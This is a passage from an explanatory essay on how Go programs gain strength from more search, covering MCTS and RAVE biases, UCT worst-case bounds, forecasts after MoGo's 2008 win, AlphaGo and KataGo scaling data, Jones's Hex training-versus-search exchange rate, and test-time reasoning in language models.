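In the race Black had already won, every version did worse with thirty times as many playouts. Conditioning failed completely, even though human experts confirmed that the remaining playouts had the right winner. Bourki and colleagues explain that a playout may reach the right result after Black has spent two unnecessary moves on the race. The averages then reflect that Black wins the race, but not that Black can safely leave it alone. None of the modified versions won more than half its games against ordinary MoGo.

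RAVE, the score based on the same move's results later in the playouts, adds a bias of its own. Martin Müller, who leads the Fuego project, posted a position in which White has one good move, and it works only if White plays it immediately. In every playout where White plays it later, White loses, so RAVE gives it a very low value and Fuego missed it. Pachi's formula illustrates why such an error can last. Pachi scores a move as

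(1 − β) × its own win rate + β × its RAVE win rate, with β = r / (r + n + rn/3000)

where n counts the playouts that chose the move at this point and r those in which it came up at any time. With no visits of its own, β is 1 and the RAVE value decides. After 3,000 visits β is at most a half. But a move with a bad RAVE value gets few visits, and Pachi by default has no exploration bonus that would send playouts to it anyway. RAVE can't be the whole explanation, though, since MoGo's trouble with capturing races persisted when Bourki and colleagues switched it off.

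### Fuego's ceiling and the 2011 debate

Richard Segal, who ran Fuego on IBM supercomputers, tried to estimate where the gains end. Using a single core, he played 1,000 full-board games per pairing between two copies of Fuego, one with N minutes for all its moves and the other with 2N. The gain shrank with each doubling, and he fitted an exponential curve that levels off at a ceiling. In a June 2011 message to the computer-go list, he estimated that Fuego on its 32-core competition machine was within 500 Elo of that ceiling. He thought the ceiling was well below expert play, and perhaps below the best programs of the day.

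Dailey, posting as Don (2011), replied that the fitted ceiling was 4,154 Elo above Fuego with one minute per game. Counting 100 Elo per rank, he got at least 41 ranks, far above any human player. That conversion is very doubtful for self-play ratings. In the forum thread in which Shawul also took part, Coulom told Laskos that one stone was worth about 230 Elo for players around 5 dan on KGS. At that rate, 4,154 Elo is 18 ranks, and halving the gain to correct for self-play inflation leaves nine. Neither Segal nor Dailey gave the rank of one-minute Fuego, so it is unclear whether nine ranks above it is expert level.

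Nick Wedd, posting as Nick (2011), objected that shrinking gains do not imply a ceiling. He pointed out that log(log(N)) also rises by less with each doubling of N, yet has no upper limit. Its gains fall approximately like 1/k, as in the third extrapolation above. Segal conceded that curve fitting might not be able to distinguish a ceiling from extremely slow improvement.

Segal also agreed that a well-written MCTS program must eventually reach perfect play, and believed he could prove it under four conditions. The tree must eventually include every legal sequence of moves, the program must score finished games correctly, and it must keep selecting the highest-scoring move forever. Finally, no move's score may drop to zero unless the program has proved that the move loses. Under these conditions, the average scores of losing moves should fall as the search finds their refutations, until a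 neglected good move has the highest score. Segal thought that most versions of RAVE met these conditions. A ceiling like Fuego's would then be a practical limit, which a better program might reach much later.

UCT can take a very long time to find the best move. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a tree with two choices at each of D levels. Leaving the main path at the first level gives a reward of (D − 1)/D, at the second (D − 2)/D, and so on down to zero. Staying on the path to the end gives a reward of 1, but the early exits look best until the search gets there. They showed that UCT may need a number of playouts given by D − 1 nested exponentials, exp(exp(...)), before it first reaches the end of the path. UCT's exploration bonus relies on a move's past results being a fair sample of its value, which they are not while the search below that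 move still favours the wrong choices.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, found an oversight in the proof and repaired it. The number of nested exponentials drops to about D − 3 log₂ D − 3, which still grows with the depth of the tree. They also proved a milder bound for the selection rule of the Go program AlphaGo and its successors. For 20 levels and a typical setting, their formula gives at least 2²⁵⁶ playouts, about 10⁷⁷, in a tree with only a million leaves. (The 10²⁰⁰ in their own worked example is more than the formula supports.)

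These bounds have little bearing on ordinary Go positions. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* deals with a tree in which all the early evidence misleads, whereas playouts in Go are usually at least roughly informative. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that such worst-case results do not explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of playouts. The bounds do show that an algorithm guaranteed to play perfectly in the limit can still make almost no progress with any number of playouts a computer could run.

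Dailey's main objection was that nobody had tested long enough to find a point where more playouts stop helping. He called the evidence anecdotal unless someone had played a few thousand games at a day per move on a single core. At 250 moves per game, 2,000 games would take about 1,400 years of processor time. Testing on difficult positions can't settle the question either, because a program that searches more may avoid positions it still couldn't solve.

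Baudiš and Gailly came closest to such a test. They ran Pachi with up to eight million playouts per move on the full board against Fuego at a constant 550,000, playing 5,000 games per setting. At the top setting, a game took more than nine hours. Pachi gained about 100 Elo per doubling in the middle of the range, around 250,000 playouts, and about 50 at the top, with no sign of a plateau. MoGo had gained only 60 Elo per doubling at around 250,000 playouts, even in self-play. This supports Segal's suspicion that the point where gains run out depends heavily on the program. But Fuego uses the same general method as Pachi, so even these gains may overstate the improvement against human players.

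## Neural-network programs and the forecasts made from the doubling rate

In August 2008, MoGo ran on 800 processor cores and beat Kim Myungwan, an 8-dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap. Bob Hearn, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College who watched the game, wrote in a report reprinted in Boylston Chess Club's *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress* (2008) that most of the audience had expected Kim to win easily. Hearn then estimated how long a program would need to reach Kim's level without a handicap.

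One of MoGo's programmers had mentioned the 63% win rate for a doubling. Hearn took this to be worth half a stone, so a full stone requires two doublings, or four times the computation. He expected hardware to improve fourfold about every four years. Kim thought a game at eight stones would be hard, so Hearn put the gap at eight stones and calculated that closing it would take 32 years, until 2040.

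Hearn recognized that the estimate could be too high or too low. The 63% figure might not hold at higher budgets or against other opponents. He had also assumed no improvement in the method, though he guessed that such improvement might save a decade. He found ten years "intuitively reasonable" and was surprised by the estimate of 32 years.

### Testing the premises

If a 63% win rate, or 92 Elo, is half a stone, then a stone is worth about 185 Elo. A 2015 tournament supports this for programs of amateur strength. Silver, Huang and colleagues rated three older programs with and without four handicap stones in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. The stones added 597 Elo for Crazy Stone, 525 for Zen and 458 for Pachi. Under the tournament's rules, four stones amount to three free moves, so a stone was worth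 199, 175 and 153 Elo respectively.

Stones are worth more to stronger players, though. A forum member used KataGo, a strong open-source program, to estimate that one move is worth 430 Elo. Black's chance of winning is 44% from the empty board and 6.2% if Black passes the first move. In *Strength as error distribution*, lightvector (2020), who wrote KataGo, cautions that this figure applies to the program's fast training games, at roughly 300 or 400 playouts per move.

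The table changes one of Hearn's premises at a time. The 60 Elo figure is MoGo's full-board gain at 256,000 playouts, and the 46 Elo figure is half the original gain, to correct for self-play inflation.

| Premises | Doublings for eight stones | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Hearn's own | 16 | 32 |
| Hardware doubles every 18 months | 16 | 24 |
| A stone is worth 230 Elo | 20 | 40 |
| A doubling adds 60 Elo | 25 | 49 |
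| A doubling adds 46 Elo | 32 | 64 |

Better data on search would therefore have pushed the date well beyond 2040. The gap was also uncertain, since it came from one game and Kim's impression of it.

A subscriber to the computer-go list replied that ten years was more likely. The subscriber assumed faster hardware, but also pointed out that MoGo's machine was small for a supercomputer, since the largest had up to 128,000 processors. Moving from 800 cores to 128,000 is 7.3 doublings, or 3.7 stones on Hearn's assumptions, without waiting for faster hardware. That assumes no loss of efficiency from running in parallel, which MoGo's cluster tests had not shown. The subscriber expected new methods to supply much of the remaining improvement.

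AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016, with no handicap. This was only seven and a half years after Kim's game, and on Hearn's premises programs would have gained less than two stones in that time. The ten-year forecast was much closer, mainly because it was right about new methods. AlphaGo played Lee on 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, far fewer than 128,000 processors.

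### What AlphaGo changed

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions from games on KGS, and it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. The value network estimates who will win from a position, and they trained it on 30 million positions from separate self-play games.

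The search chooses the move with the highest score, where

score = average result + c × P × √(parent visits) / (1 + visits)

and P is the policy network's probability for the move. AlphaGo set c to 5. Suppose a position has had 100 playouts. Move A has a probability of 0.4 and 60 visits, so its second term is 0.33. Move B has a probability of 0.001 and no visits, and its second term is only 0.05. The search may never try B. Under UCT an unvisited move has an infinite score, so the program must try every legal move once before it can concentrate on any.

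When AlphaGo reached the end of a path through the tree, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the simulated games and used only the network's estimate. A "playout" in such a program is one pass through the tree that ends in a network evaluation. It takes far more computation than a playout in earlier programs and provides far more information.

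To find out what each part contributed, Silver and colleagues rated versions of AlphaGo on one type of machine, with 48 processors and 8 GPUs (graphics chips that also run neural networks):

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Search with simulated games, no networks | 1457 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |
| Search with value network and simulated games | 2077 |
| Search with both networks, no simulated games | 2177 |
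| Search with policy network and simulated games | 2416 |
| Search with all three | 2890 |

The two networks together add 1,433 Elo, about six amateur ranks at the 230 Elo per rank that Silver and colleagues use. Running the full program on 25 times as many processors and 22 times as many GPUs added only 250 Elo. The 1,433 Elo comparison is slightly unfair to the version without networks, which did not use the GPUs. But with a single GPU and less time per move, the full program was still rated 2181, which is 724 Elo higher than the version without networks.

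Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to evaluate positions and choose moves. AlphaGo, running on one machine, was rated within 20 Elo of Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, whereas MoGo, running on 800 cores, had needed a nine-stone handicap against Kim. Conventional programs had also improved. Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 processors without deep networks, was rated 979 Elo, or about four ranks, below Fan Hui.

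*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* rates the version that played Lee 595 Elo above the version that beat Fan Hui. This gain is harder to break down because the later version had larger networks, longer training and faster chips. The paper's tests of network design separate the causes better because they kept the search and the training games the same. A better architecture added over 600 Elo, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero on 4 TPUs beat the version that had beaten Lee, which ran on 48, by 100 games to 0.

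Hardware still mattered for training, which Hearn's calculation left out because it counted only the computation spent during play. Training the original AlphaGo's networks took about a month on 50 GPUs before the program played any matches.

### The gain per doubling with networks

A better network makes a program stronger at every playout budget, but it could either raise or lower the Elo gained per doubling. It leaves search fewer mistakes to correct, which should reduce the gain, but it also makes each playout more reliable, which should increase it.

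AlphaGo's hardware tests give a first measurement, at two seconds per move:

| Doubling | Elo before | Elo after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 threads, 8 GPUs | 2203 | 2393 | 190 |
| 2 to 4 threads | 2393 | 2564 | 171 |
| 4 to 8 threads | 2564 | 2665 | 101 |
| 8 to 16 threads | 2665 | 2778 | 113 |
| 16 to 32 threads | 2778 | 2867 | 89 |
| 1 to 2 GPUs, 40 threads | 2181 | 2738 | 557 |
| 2 to 4 GPUs | 2738 | 2850 | 112 |
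| 4 to 8 GPUs | 2850 | 2890 | 40 |

The 557-point jump probably reflects forty threads waiting for one GPU. The later declines may come as much from shortages elsewhere in the machine as from diminishing returns to search. Across many machines, increasing the number of GPUs from 64 to 280, and CPUs in proportion, raised the rating from 2937 to 3168, or 108 Elo per doubling. The last step, from 176 GPUs to 280, added only 28 points.

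AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 Elo when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with five seconds of search. A smaller network made 1,600 playouts in about 0.4 seconds, so the larger one could make perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 in five seconds. The gap of 2,130 Elo therefore covers 13 or 14 doublings, at an average of 150 to 160 Elo each. With a gap that large, the stronger version would be expected to lose only about one game in 200,000, so the figure depends on adding up gaps between intermediate opponents.

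Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested doublings directly in *ELF OpenGo* by having their reimplementation of DeepMind's method play itself, with one side having twice the playouts, at budgets from 800 to 25,600. The doubled side won 80–90% of its games as White but 55–75% as Black, and its win rate as Black fell towards 50% as the budget grew. Tian and colleagues summarized the gain from doubling as about 200 Elo and suggested that the program had a skill ceiling as Black.

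The komi of 7.5 points favoured White, so White's results overstate the value of the extra playouts and Black's understate it. If the advantage of colour and the gain from doubling add up on the Elo scale, averaging the Elo gaps for Black and White cancels the advantage of colour. The gain is then between 216 and 287 Elo when the doubled copy wins 75% of its games as Black, and between 121 and 191 when it wins 50%. The gain does shrink, but much of Black's apparent ceiling is probably due to White's advantage growing as both sides play better. Tian and colleagues also tried different networks on the two sides, in case the doubled copy was benefiting from predicting the moves of an identical network, and still got about 200 Elo.

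A small test from 2016 gave similar numbers. *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines* reports games between two copies of a Crazy Stone version with neural networks, one with 10 seconds per move and the other with 5. The copy with more time won 58 of 80 games on a phone and 56 of 80 on a computer 10 to 12 times as fast, for gains of 168 and 147 Elo. Each gain has a 95% margin of error of about 85 points, too large to tell whether the gain fell on the faster computer. Converted to ranks, the gains were 0.87 on the phone, where the program played at about 3 dan, and 0.63 on the computer, where it played at about 6 dan. Most of that decline comes from each rank spanning more Elo at higher levels.

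*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that KataGo's Elo rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of playouts. The paper's main network was 325 Elo stronger with 8 playouts than with no search, and 1,762 stronger with 512, an average gain of about 240 Elo for each of the six doublings from 8 to 512. For an older network, the paper extrapolated a gain of 834 Elo from 1,600 playouts to 80,000, which is only about 148 per doubling. The gain per doubling may therefore shrink at higher playout counts, although the older network may simply gain less from each doubling.

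These ratings come from games among KataGo networks, and the main experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how little such ratings may reveal about other opponents. They trained an adversary that lures KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. Amateurs can beat this adversary easily, yet it won 95.7% of games against KataGo at 4,096 playouts per move and 72% against KataGo at ten million. The second win rate is 375 Elo lower, spread over 11 doublings, so each doubling gained KataGo about 33 Elo against this opponent. (The version with 4,096 playouts had an extra rule against passing too early, but was otherwise about as strong.)

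Neither of the main publications on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for several games, includes a curve of strength against thinking time in Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) plots Elo against thinking time only for chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues again vary the thinking time only in those two games. For Go they give a training curve and the result of a match in which AlphaZero won 61% of the games against AlphaGo Zero.

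*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports about 81 Elo per doubling for an AlphaZero-type chess program, tested with one network against a fixed opponent. The program's score rose from 53.7% at 400 playouts to 74.8% at 1,600. Chess figures don't transfer to Go, partly because frequent draws compress the Elo scale.

More search does not always help a network in Go either. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested programs on a 13x13 board. One program with a neural network beat the same network playing without search in 83% of games at 100 playouts and 78% at 1,600, with lower figures in between. Another program, which used evolved heuristics, improved its win rate from 86% to 93% over the same range, or about 34 Elo per doubling. Both programs lost nearly all their games to KataGo running one playout per move.

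### Trading training for search

A program's builder can use computation for training or for play, and needs to know how much of one makes up for less of the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes with the AlphaZero method and saved 2,800 versions during training. Another program plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9x9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure how far below it each version was.

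Ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo, or 150 per doubling, until a program approached perfect play. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. As the logarithm of search increased, each network's strength rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. On the 9x9 board, a program with ten times the training computation needed about one-fifteenth of the search to reach the same strength.

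If 15 times the search is worth the same 500 Elo as ten times the training, each doubling of search adds about 128 Elo on the steep part of the curve. At 120 Elo per doubling, twice the search would double the odds of winning. Jones noticed the same pattern in a very simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. Jones thought the resemblance might be a coincidence.

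The exchange rate surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less compute than training. He reasoned that search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve play in all positions. The rate also leaves out how often each is done. A program is trained once but searches at every move, so heavy use favours training.

### Longer reasoning in language models

Language models can also use more computation on an answer, by writing a longer chain of reasoning or trying several solutions. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents Jones's exchange rate alongside OpenAI's results for o1, its first reasoning model. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, o1's accuracy rose with both training and test-time computation. OpenAI plotted these gains against the logarithm of computation, as Go programmers had done. The exchange rate may not apply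 to language models. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the evidence for a similar law in these models as limited, because the necessary training runs are expensive.

The vertical axis also differs, showing accuracy on a set of problems instead of Elo. Accuracy resembles a score against a fixed opponent and stops rising once the model solves every problem, as Lazarus's score as Black did on 7x7. Improvements from 50% to 60% and from 85% to 95% are both ten points, but neither has a standard conversion to Elo. Models that play each other can be rated in Elo directly, as *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) does for language models playing Go.

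A Go program also has an exact simulator, which gives the position after each move and the winner of a finished game. On most other tasks a language model has no such simulator, so search methods need a verifier, often another trained model, to judge unfinished reasoning. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes search of this kind, which uses the verifier's scores to choose which lines of reasoning to extend. If the verifier is wrong, more search may find more answers that only look good.

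More playouts can reduce performance when a program learns its own model of a game's rules, as DeepMind's MuZero does. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that more playouts improved MuZero's play in Go, where the learned model was accurate enough. In an Atari game of Pac-Man, performance fell after thousands of playouts, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. The guarantee that MCTS approaches perfect play assumes correct rules and correct final scores, so the limit on performance may be much lower for a language model with a fallible verifier.

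The closest equivalent of a doubling test for a language model is to keep the model fixed and vary only how long it reasons. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-120B in a game tournament. The model considered more continuations and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium. Comparing two settings can show that extra reasoning helped, but not whether the benefit shrinks as reasoning increases.

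*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with two reference Go programs, plain MCTS and KataGo, each using 200 playouts. The test set was 600 life-and-death problems, local positions in which one move saves or kills a group. The study reconstructed a search tree from each language model's written reasoning and measured its search efficiency, which is higher when the model considers the correct move early and spends little effort on wrong ones.

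Most of the models, released by early 2026, searched more like plain MCTS than like KataGo. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80% of the easy problems when it could choose from four moves, but 19% of the hardest problems tested when it had to find the move itself. Longer reasoning did not reliably mean better search. Bai and colleagues ranked the quality of search but did not measure a gain per doubling, because they had only summaries of the reasoning for some commercial models and 200 playouts have no fixed equivalent in words of reasoning.
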